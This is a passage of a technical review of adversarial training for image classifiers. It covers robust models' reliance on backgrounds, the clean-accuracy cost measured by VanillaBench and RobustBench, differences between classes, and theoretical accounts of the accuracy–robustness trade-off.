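Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi then compared standard networks with 20 adversarially trained ones. The 20 were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet with five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255.

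One of their tests used ImageNet-9, a dataset with nine broad classes such as dog, vehicle and insect. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) made it for *Noise or Signal* by cutting the main object out of each photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In one version, the new background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other, from an image of a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Both versions contain the rough edges left by cutting, so the gap mostly reflects whether the background matches the object.

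Xiao and colleagues found gaps of 6 to 14 percentage points for standard ImageNet models. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a standard model trained on the nine classes predict the background's class. Models trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger background gap than the standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks did. A less accurate model has less accuracy to lose, so Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also divided the gap by accuracy on matching backgrounds. By this measure, the ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

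The robust ResNet-50's lower overall accuracy may explain part of this difference. It classifies only 56% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for the standard one, and Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models depend less on backgrounds. Their least accurate ImageNet model, a standard MobileNet, fell from 69.7% to 56.1%, a relative drop of 19.5%. A comparison with standard ResNets of equal accuracy would help separate the effect of lower accuracy from that of adversarial training.

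The Waterbirds dataset contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi kept each network's representation fixed, trained only a new final layer on this data, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background did not match. Accuracy fell more than in the corresponding standard network for all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones, and the drop generally grew with the training budget. Because the new layer learned from images with a strong background correlation, the test shows how easily a classifier can pick up the background from a robust representation. It does not directly show what the original ImageNet classifier used.

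### Adding noise to the object or the background

Pasted photographs look artificial, but researchers can also add noise to one part of an ordinary photograph and measure how much accuracy falls. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for such tests called RIVAL10. It has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, and the object in each photograph is outlined.

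They define relative foreground sensitivity as

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is the average of the two. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. If noise on the object reduces accuracy to 60% and noise on the background reduces it to 80%, the score is 0.20/0.60, or 0.33. Accuracies of 85% and 95% give a smaller gap but a higher score of 0.50, because so little room is left for a gap. A negative score means that noise on the background does more harm.

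Moayeri, Pope and colleagues trained a new final layer for each model, after which all the models had over 90% accuracy on the unaltered photographs. This largely removes the problem of unequal accuracy. Robust ResNets, all trained with ℓ2 attacks, had the lowest average score of any group, far below standard ResNets. They also lost more accuracy than most other groups when the researchers replaced the background with plain grey. A robust network could score low because it tolerates noise on the object unusually well, even if it uses the background no more than a standard network does. The grey-background test avoids this problem because it leaves the object unchanged.

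The same study compared each model's GradCAM maps with the outlines of the objects. On average, the maps overlapped with the object about equally well for all groups of models, even though the groups differed greatly in foreground sensitivity. The robust networks' greater dependence on the background was therefore not visible in the maps. This result concerns GradCAM, so it doesn't directly test input gradients.

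Singla and colleagues' annotations allow a similar test with all thousand ImageNet classes. They used the components of the robust network to mark core and spurious regions in more than a million images, in a dataset called Salient ImageNet-1M. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi calculated relative core sensitivity from it with the same formula, using core regions in place of the object. Their results for the 20 robust ResNets were mixed:

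| Test | ℓ2-trained networks | ℓ∞-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | Larger background gap in 9 of 10 | Larger background gap in 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | Larger fall in accuracy in 10 of 10 | Larger fall in accuracy in 6 of 10 |
| RIVAL10 | Lower foreground sensitivity | Lower foreground sensitivity |
| Salient ImageNet-1M | Core sensitivity falls as the budget grows | Core sensitivity does not fall |

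Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suggest an explanation for the last result, which is that spurious features have a smaller scale when there are a thousand classes. An attacker may need only a small change to make one kind of woodland look like the usual surroundings of another animal, but a much larger one to turn the surroundings of a ship into those of a deer. Under the linear theory, ℓ∞ training would then give the model little reason to use such features. They proposed this after seeing the result and did not measure the scale of the features. An experiment by Xiao and colleagues gives the explanation weak support. When they divided nine classes into 144, the background gap of standard models shrank by only 2.3 points.

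The effect of the training budget is also uncertain. On RIVAL10, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi found that foreground sensitivity fell as the ℓ2 budget rose, while Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that the budget made little difference.

Results for other convolutional networks are similar. A wide ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ2 budget of 5 had a background gap 50% larger than its standard counterpart, and ℓ2-trained versions of five further architectures also fitted the pattern. But some wide ResNets trained with ℓ∞ attacks seemed to rely on spurious features less than the standard network did. The theory can explain why ℓ∞ training might ignore a spurious feature, but Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi acknowledge that it does not explain why reliance would fall below that of the standard network. The evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on backgrounds is therefore fairly consistent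 for ℓ2 budgets and much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets, which are more common in robustness benchmarks.

### When the usual background is missing

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi used two more datasets to test whether robust models do badly on all unfamiliar images or mainly on those with unusual backgrounds. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults, which affect both the object and the background. For ObjectNet, people photographed household objects in their own homes, in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

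On ImageNet-C, the robust networks kept a roughly constant fraction of their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, about the same fraction as standard networks. On ObjectNet, which shows objects at unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, the robust networks kept a smaller fraction than standard ones. This supports the idea that robust networks lose more accuracy when the usual correlations break. However, an unusual angle also changes how the object looks, so the result can't be attributed to backgrounds alone.

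Relying on a spurious feature can raise robust accuracy. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tinted CIFAR-10 images so that five classes were usually slightly red and the other five usually slightly green. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images without adversarial training, varying how reliably the tint matched the class. Networks trained with more reliable tints were more accurate under attack on test images with the same tints. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as clean accuracy.

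This is unsurprising given the size of the tint. It raised one colour channel by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, or about 64 brightness levels, so an attacker limited to changes of eight levels could not remove it. Backgrounds had a similar effect on ImageNet-9. Networks were more accurate under attack when trained and tested on images with matching backgrounds than on images with random ones, and this gap was nearly always larger than the gap in clean accuracy.

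The training and test images in a robustness benchmark usually come from the same source, so the background is as helpful in testing as it was in training. The attacks also make only small changes, which leave most backgrounds recognisable. A model can therefore gain robust accuracy by using the background, and its benchmark score will not show that it would fail on images from another source.

### Why robust models ignore some backgrounds but not others

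In the earlier experiments, robust models ignored the uninformative half of BlockMNIST images and responded relatively little to noise on an added letter A, but those distractors, unlike the correlated features here, carried no information about the class. In the linear theory, giving weight to an unrelated feature raises both the ordinary error and the norm. For example, if the second feature were unrelated to the class, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5) would raise the ℓ2 norm from 1 to 1.12 and make the predictions worse. Adversarial training therefore discourages models from using unrelated features, but it may encourage them to use correlated ones.

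A spurious feature, unlike a distractor, is correlated with the label in the training data, so statistically it is part of the signal. Even if the best classifier's gradient lies on the signal manifold, then, it may not lie on the object. If ships nearly always appear on water in the training data, the water is part of the signal, and even the best possible classifier for that dataset may respond to it.

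Distractors, the parts of an image that are independent of its label, are harder to find when a dataset has more classes. The background can be independent of the label when the only classes are cats and dogs, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that it can carry information about the class when the classes are many and diverse. In their example, a dataset mixes natural photographs with images of deep space. A black sky full of stars rules out most animals, so no set of background pixels is independent of the label. The whole image is then signal, and we can no longer expect even the best classifier's gradient to pick out the object.

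Part of the difficulty comes from defining signal and distractor as sets of pixels. The background of a street photograph might show that the scene is a city, while its exact brightness is irrelevant to the class. The same pixels carry both kinds of information, so a mask cannot separate them. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that defining signal and distractor as directions in image space might avoid the problem, but they leave this to future work.

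Using the background is sometimes reasonable. In Singla and colleagues' example of a lit match, glare can hide the matchstick, and the flame is good evidence that one is there. People also use context to recognise blurred or distant objects. But the correlation must hold where people use the model, and neither a gradient map nor a test set from the same source as the training data can show whether it will.

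### Small objects and crowded scenes

Most ImageNet photographs show one large object near the centre. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, estimate that the labelled objects fill about half of the image on average. To test less typical pictures, they cut out objects, resized them and pasted them onto either their original background, with the gap filled in, or the background of another image. The table shows accuracy for objects in the centre of the image. The transformer was pretrained on images and text as a CLIP model before its ImageNet training.

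| Object's share of the image | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | Transformer, own background | Transformer, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65.87% | 46.58% | 71.31% | 46.43% |
| 14% | 56.46% | 28.44% | 63.65% | 28.56% |
| 6% | 38.62% | 8.71% | 44.78% | 7.15% |

Small objects are harder to recognise even on their own background, and an unfamiliar background reduces accuracy far more when the object is small. The unfamiliar background removed 29% of the ResNet-50's accuracy for the largest objects and 77% for the smallest. Position mattered less. Moving the smallest objects to a corner of their own backgrounds reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy from 38.62% to 32.53%. Stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) improved accuracy for small objects in the centre but reduced it for objects in the corner of a random background.

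These models all had standard training, so the results do not show whether adversarial training makes the problem worse. The linear theory suggests that ℓ2 training might make it worse. Halving the width and height of an object leaves a quarter of its pixels, so erasing it takes a perturbation with about half the ℓ2 length, while the background becomes larger and harder to erase. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel by ε regardless of the object's size, so this argument does not apply in the same way to ℓ∞ training.

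A brief search found no direct test of this prediction, and no study that compared how much standard and adversarially trained models rely on the wrong features in scenes with several objects, partly hidden objects or heavy clutter. ImageNet-9 does not allow this comparison because Xiao and colleagues kept only images with exactly one labelled object. In a street scene, the misleading evidence might be another object, such as a bicycle beside a pedestrian, rather than a background that researchers can easily swap.

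The same search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that repeated the background tests on adversarially trained transformers or robust CLIP models. Results for the standard versions of these models don't support a confident guess about the robust ones. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise increased and coped well with grey backgrounds. Singla and colleagues found that transformers were more sensitive to spurious features than convolutional networks, and that CLIP models were highly sensitive to them. The two studies used different images, classes and regions, so the ranking of models may depend on the test.

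### Breaking the link with the background

If a model relies on backgrounds because they predict the label, developers can change the training data so that backgrounds no longer predict it. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-9 images with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on such images was 17.3 points higher than that of a network trained on the original photographs, and its background gap almost disappeared. Adversarial training, larger datasets and finer classes did not come close to this improvement. The network trained on random backgrounds was less accurate on the original photographs, where the background would have helped.

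Swapping backgrounds requires knowing where the object is. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) reduced the labelling this takes by roughly marking the object in a few hundred images and training a small network to find it in the rest. A second network filled the hole left in each background. During training, they pasted randomly resized, shifted and rotated objects onto randomly chosen backgrounds.

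Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of object and background it handles worst. In one Waterbirds experiment, every training image had a matching background, so no waterbird appeared on land. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, while background swapping reached 92.2% with only 287 marked images. In a synthetic dataset of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks, whose usual surroundings changed between training and testing, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

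The method worked nearly as well when averages of the pixel values replaced the filled-in backgrounds, but much worse when the markings missed parts of the bird. The pasted images can also show objects in impossible places or at impossible sizes. Both datasets contain one main object per image and a few kinds of background, so success on them is only limited evidence that the method works in crowded scenes.

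Singla and colleagues instead kept each background in place and made it less useful to the model. During training, they added random noise outside the core regions and penalised the size of the gradient there. Unlike gradient-norm regularisation, this penalty applies only where people or dataset annotations have marked the object as absent. Accuracy with noise on the non-core regions rose by 12 points, and clean accuracy rose slightly. The test used the same kind of noise as the training, so the result may overstate how well the method handles new, realistic backgrounds.

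*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) describes a different approach, which alters the object itself. Models are trained on images altered towards another class and labelled with that class. The paper reports that the models relied heavily on backgrounds when the alterations were ordinary adversarial perturbations, and less when the alterations were plausible changes to the picture. Adversarial training keeps the original labels, so these results are not direct evidence about it.

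Roder and Schweighofer did not include adversarially trained models in their comparison. Under the linear theory, background swapping and adversarial training should work well together, because putting weight on a background that no longer predicts the label only gives an attacker more to exploit. A model trained with both might still score lower on a standard robustness benchmark, where the background matches the object and relying on it helps against small perturbations.

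## How much clean accuracy does adversarial training cost?

On average, robust image classifiers are about 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ordinary test images than standard models with the same architecture. The loss depends on the dataset and the perturbation budget. It also depends heavily on which standard model is used for comparison, and many papers on robust models don't include one.

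### Choosing a reference model

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy and robust accuracy. Bunzel points out that a clean accuracy of 84% doesn't show whether making the model robust lowered it by 2 points or 10, although a developer might accept only the smaller loss. VanillaBench reports the accuracy gap for 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, which is each model's clean accuracy minus that of a reference model.

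Comparing robust models with one another doesn't show how much clean accuracy adversarial training loses. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong robust ImageNet models. The weakest, a ResNet-101, has 71.0% clean and 42.2% robust accuracy. The strongest, a large transformer called Swin-L, has 79.7% and 62.3%. Both figures rise together across the four models because newer and larger networks with better training do better on both measures.

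Comparing a robust model with the best published standard model shows how much accuracy a developer who could use any model gives up by choosing the robust one. The gap reflects adversarial training as well as differences in network size, design and training data. Comparing only with standard models available in the same year is fairer to older robust models but changes little in practice. The best CIFAR-10 accuracy had already reached 99.37% by 2019, and Bunzel's best ImageNet figure, 91.0%, dates from 2022.

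Comparing a robust model with a standard model of the same architecture comes closest to isolating the clean accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Bunzel also compares robust models with the median published standard model, but this is less useful because the ImageNet entries range from 38.1% to 91.0% accuracy, and some of the weakest models learned from only a few examples per class.

### The gaps in VanillaBench

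The table shows average gaps in percentage points. The last column covers only the ten models with the highest robust accuracy on each track.

| Track | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to best of same year | Gap to same architecture | Ten most robust, gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.92 | −7.59 | −5.85 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.70 | −3.50 | −5.70 |
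| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −29.40 | −17.47 | −21.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −17.76 | −8.52 | −13.06 |

On ImageNet, the gap in clean accuracy between an adversarially trained model and the best model shrinks by about half when the comparison is instead with a normally trained model of the same architecture. That half is due to the choice of network and its training data rather than adversarial training.

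The ten most robust models on each track lost less clean accuracy than the average robust model. Many of them are also newer, and the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

A few robust models have higher clean accuracy than their matched reference, by 0.4 points at most. At the other extreme, one CIFAR-10 model has 44.73% clean accuracy, 54.77 points below the best standard model. That accuracy is not typical of adversarial training, because RobustBench lists the model as a verifiably robust network, meaning that its developers can prove part of its robustness.

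### How reliable are the matched gaps?

Bunzel found a reference for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these references are proxies. When nobody had published an architecture's standard accuracy, Bunzel used that of a related architecture. For example, the smaller WideResNet-40-8 stands in for WideResNet-70-16, a very large convolutional network that many robustness researchers use.

Restricting the comparison to exact matches narrows the gap, as the abstract states, but only on CIFAR-100, where the average changes from −17.47 to −13.96. On CIFAR-10 the gap widens slightly, from −7.59 to −7.92 under ℓ∞ and from −3.50 to −4.04 under ℓ2. The ImageNet figure stays the same because all 30 matches were already exact. These changes partly reflect which models remain, since only ten CIFAR-100 models and nine ℓ2 models have exact matches.

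The CIFAR-100 average also appears to contain a mistake. Bunzel places a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is exactly the proxy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it is implausible for CIFAR-100, where the standard WideResNet-28-10 in the same comparison reaches 80.75%. The largest matched gap on CIFAR-100, 34.48 points for a model with 60.86% clean accuracy, implies the same reference. RobustBench lists six CIFAR-100 models with the WideResNet-70-16 architecture alone, and using 80.75% as the reference for all six would shrink the average gap from 17.5 points to about 15.2. The average for exact matches avoids this problem, so 14 points is the safer estimate.

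Some figure captions also contradict the tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the average in the tables is 87.49%. The clean and robust accuracies in the tables agree with the leaderboard, so the captions are probably wrong.

Even when the standard and robust models have exactly the same architecture, their training can differ. Bunzel uses a reference accuracy of 96.0% for a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists a standard model with the same architecture at 94.78%, so differences in training alone can change the measured accuracy gap by more than a percentage point. For ImageNet, Bunzel used accuracies from an older training recipe instead of an improved one, which probably makes the gaps look smaller.

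Comparisons in which one team trains the same network both normally and adversarially avoid most of these problems. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, Ganz and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 11.1 points of clean accuracy, while Aggarwal and colleagues' network lost 3.6 from a lower starting accuracy. The average loss in VanillaBench is nearly 8 points.

### From points to errors

For the typical matched reference on ImageNet, losing 8.5 points of accuracy means about half as many errors again. Its accuracy is about 83%, so it misclassifies about 17 of every 100 images, and the loss raises this to about 25.

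The same loss of accuracy causes a larger relative increase in errors when the standard model makes few of them. If a standard model has error rate e and the robust model loses g points, errors grow by a factor of (e + g)/e. On CIFAR-10, the typical matched reference has an error rate of 4%, so the average ℓ∞ gap of 7.6 points raises the rate to 11.6%. The robust model makes nearly three times as many errors, although it loses fewer points than the average ImageNet model. For ℓ2 models on CIFAR-10, the error rate rises from about 4.7% to 8.2%.

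The choice of standard model for comparison affects these ratios even more than it affects the gaps. The leading robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has an error rate of 6.3%, which is about 1.6 times that of a standard WideResNet-28-10 but more than 12 times that of the best standard model (0.5%).

### Newer and stronger models

All the robust models in VanillaBench date from 2024 or earlier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model among them is MeanSparse, which adds an operation to an existing robust network. RobustBench has lowered the model's listed robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% because a further attack succeeded on more images. As of April 2026, the leaderboard therefore ranks it below the network it modifies, a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack reduced a MeanSparse model's robust accuracy from 44.78% to 42.25%.

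The leaderboard also lists MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with a standard one and gives up some robust accuracy for higher clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues reported higher clean and robust accuracy than the leaderboard's top models. Their models do not appear on the April 2026 leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under ℓ∞.

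| Model | Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Large transformer (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (top of the leaderboard) | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 83.08% | 41.80% |
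| Large transformer (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| MeanSparse Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

On CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Wu and colleagues' model reached 97.00% clean accuracy and 86.06% robust accuracy. They tested their models with AutoAttack, but the MeanSparse results show that a further attack can lower robust accuracy figures like these by one or two percentage points.

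Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model almost matches the 96.0% clean accuracy of a standard WideResNet-28-10, and their CIFAR-100 model exceeds that network's 80.75%. But they also trained with millions of synthetic images, so these results don't show that adversarial training no longer reduces clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, their smaller transformer reached only 77.16% clean accuracy when trained on the original images alone, but 94.40% when nine tenths of the images were synthetic. A fair comparison would train the same transformer on the same images for the same time, but without attacks. Without that comparison, we know that the newest robust models are quite accurate, but not how much more accurate they would have been with standard training.

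VanillaBench also omits the most robust ImageNet model. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reported 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 for a billion-parameter network, about nine points more than MeanSparse. They trained it on a dataset of more than a billion images, so a fair reference would need similar data.

Some research from 2026 aims to train small networks better rather than set new records. Teymourian and colleagues used a fast training method on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with a hundred classes. At the large budget of 8/255, their small network reached 57.26% clean and 18.56% robust accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that its training method improves both clean and robust accuracy in experiments with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28-10. Such an improvement over earlier robust models reduces the loss of clean accuracy but doesn't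 show that the loss has disappeared.

### Some classes lose much more than others

An average gap also hides differences between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same small residual network on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks at 8/255. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the differences do not come from a shortage of examples. The table shows the two classes with the highest error rates under standard training and the two with the lowest.

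| Class | Clean error, standard | Clean error, robust | Increase in points | Error under attack, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 23.5 | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 16.9 | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 2.9 | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 4.3 | 34.3% |

The robust model's clean error averaged 15.5%, less than half its error on cats. Cats also gained the least protection, since an attacker could still fool the model on more than four fifths of them. Xu and colleagues observed similar results with a WideResNet, on the SVHN house numbers, with ℓ2 training and with randomized smoothing.

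Whether adversarial training hurts the already difficult classes most depends on how we measure the loss. It roughly tripled the error rates for both cats and cars, but this meant about 23 more mistakes per 100 cats and only 4 more per 100 cars. For someone who depends on the classifier, the added mistakes matter more than the ratio.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports that standard models are also more accurate on some classes than others, and that adversarial training tends to increase the difference. Xu and colleagues call the differences under standard training negligible, but their own figures show about six times as many errors on cats as on cars.

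To show why this can happen, Xu and colleagues analysed two classes of equal size, one more spread out than the other. In a one-dimensional version, the compact class could have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the spread-out class a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. The threshold with the fewest clean errors would then be −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class.

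An attacker with a budget of 1 can move every point one unit towards the other class, so robust training has to separate classes with means of −1 and 1. The best threshold is 0.24, closer to the mean of the spread-out class. On clean data, this threshold misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the spread-out class. The average error rises by just 1.6 points, from 8.5% to 10.1%, but the error on the spread-out class rises by nearly 7 points.

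The example shows how robust training can shift errors towards a harder class, but it also predicts that the easier class will improve. In deep networks, the error rates for ships and cars both rose, so the shift seems to occur on top of a general loss of accuracy.

Later work found similar differences in robust accuracy between classes. In *WAT* (2023), a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an average robust accuracy of 46% under twenty steps of PGD, but 23% for the worst class. The paper proposes minimising the highest error rate of any class instead of the average. *GF-Score* (2026) describes several other attempts to reduce the disparity, including methods that give weak classes more weight or adjust the attack strength for each class. Researchers were still publishing new methods in 2026.

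Overall accuracy weights each class by its share of the test images, so a large loss on one class may barely lower it. Suppose pedestrians make up 2% of the test images in a driving dataset, and adversarial training raises the model's error rate on them from 5% to 30%. If accuracy on the other classes stays the same, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. ImageNet has a thousand equally common classes, so failing on every image of one class would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

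RobustBench's leaderboards and VanillaBench's tables give only overall accuracy, so a developer can't tell from them which classes a robust model has lost accuracy on. An attacker could also find and target the weakest class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* gives the example of a driving system whose weakest class is "human".

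## Why does clean accuracy fall?

Some researchers argue that accuracy and robustness conflict in the images themselves, in which case no amount of data or computing power will restore the lost accuracy. Others blame training that uses too few images, too simple a classifier, or perturbations large enough to change what an image shows.

### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues built a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Each label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p, for example 0.95, and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

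A single weak feature gives almost no information about the label, but the average of all d of them has a standard deviation of only 1/√d. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, this average is centered three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η (0.06 here) can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature. This moves their mean from ηy to −ηy, so they look exactly like the weak features of the other class.

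The proof compares attacked inputs with clean ones that the classifier cannot tell apart from them. Let u be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is right, and v its error rate on clean inputs whose strong feature is wrong. Then

clean error = pu + (1 − p)v

Now take an input whose strong feature is right. After the attack, its strong feature still points to the true class, while its weak features point to the other class. It looks exactly like a clean input from the other class whose strong feature is wrong. An answer that is correct for one of these inputs is incorrect for the other, so the classifier is right about the attacked input with probability v. By the same reasoning, it is right with probability u about attacked inputs whose strong feature was already wrong. Therefore

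robust accuracy ≤ pv + (1 − p)u

If the clean error is at most δ, the right-hand side is largest when u = 0 and v = δ/(1 − p). Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed pδ/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, this limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

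More data would not help, because the proof applies to every possible classifier, including one built with exact knowledge of the distribution. A larger training set would only show more clearly that the weak features together predict the label better than the strong one.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when data are scarce. In a small dataset, some pixels correlate with the label only by chance, and adversarial training keeps a model from relying on many of them. Tsipras and colleagues saw this benefit on small training sets, most clearly on MNIST, but it faded and then reversed as they added images. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 8/255 reduced clean accuracy from 92.20% to 79.57%.

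They also trained with batches in which half the images were unaltered. Clean accuracy rose to 84.72%, but robust accuracy fell from 41.93% to 37.56%. The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training therefore does not come simply from a lack of unaltered images.

### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to real images. It defines a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. If each image has a label y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful when the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful when this average stays positive even after an attacker changes each image to make y·f(x) as small as the attack budget allows.

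In the task above, the attack could reduce the strong feature's average only from 0.90 to 0.84. It changes each weak feature's average from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features are therefore useful but non-robust, the kind that adversarial training discourages a model from using.

To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

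1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class at random, such as cat.
2. Use a standard network to find a small perturbation that makes the network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the perturbed image "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In a stricter version, the target depends on the original class, so every image of a dog might be labelled "cat". A network that learned to recognise the visible dog would then give the wrong answer on test images.

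| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Target set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain patterns that also help classify ordinary images. With random targets, the perturbations might also have changed robust features slightly. The stricter version is better evidence because the visible features point to the wrong class.

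Ilyas and colleagues also constructed images that kept mostly the features that a robust network uses. Standard training on these images, without any attacks, produced a fairly robust classifier.

Not every adversarial example uses such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reproduces the relabelling experiment but separates out "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights. Removing these bugs need not reduce clean accuracy, because they do not help the network classify ordinary images.

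These experiments support the idea that adversarial training takes useful information away from a network, but they do not show that losing it must lower accuracy. If a dog's outline and an invisible pattern in its fur each reveal the class, a robust network could ignore the pattern and be just as accurate. Ilyas and colleagues describe a dataset of this kind, on which standard training produces an accurate but fragile classifier and robust training produces one that is perfectly accurate and robust. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable only if non-robust features contain information about the class that robust features lack.

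### How far apart are the classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that a classifier of natural images can be both accurate and robust. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table shows the smallest distances, converted to brightness levels on the 0–255 scale and rounded.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Between training images | From a test image to a training image |
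|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 levels | 188 levels | 207 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 54 levels | 56 levels |
| SVHN | 8 levels | 24 levels | 28 levels |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 levels | 46 levels | 57 levels |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. Even on SVHN, where the classes are closest together, the smallest distance between images of different classes is three times the attack budget.

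Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least 2r apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that withstands any perturbation smaller than r. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classification stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is about 27 levels.

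Building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, not just those in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances within a dataset do not prove that the classes are separated everywhere.

A finite dataset can also look well separated even when accuracy and robustness conflict. Suppose we drew a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 from Tsipras and colleagues' task with 10,000 weak features. Almost certainly, every pair of examples from different classes would differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. Yet an attack that changes each feature by only 0.06 defeats every highly accurate classifier. The measured distances are therefore compatible with a robust and accurate classifier, but they are weak evidence that one exists.

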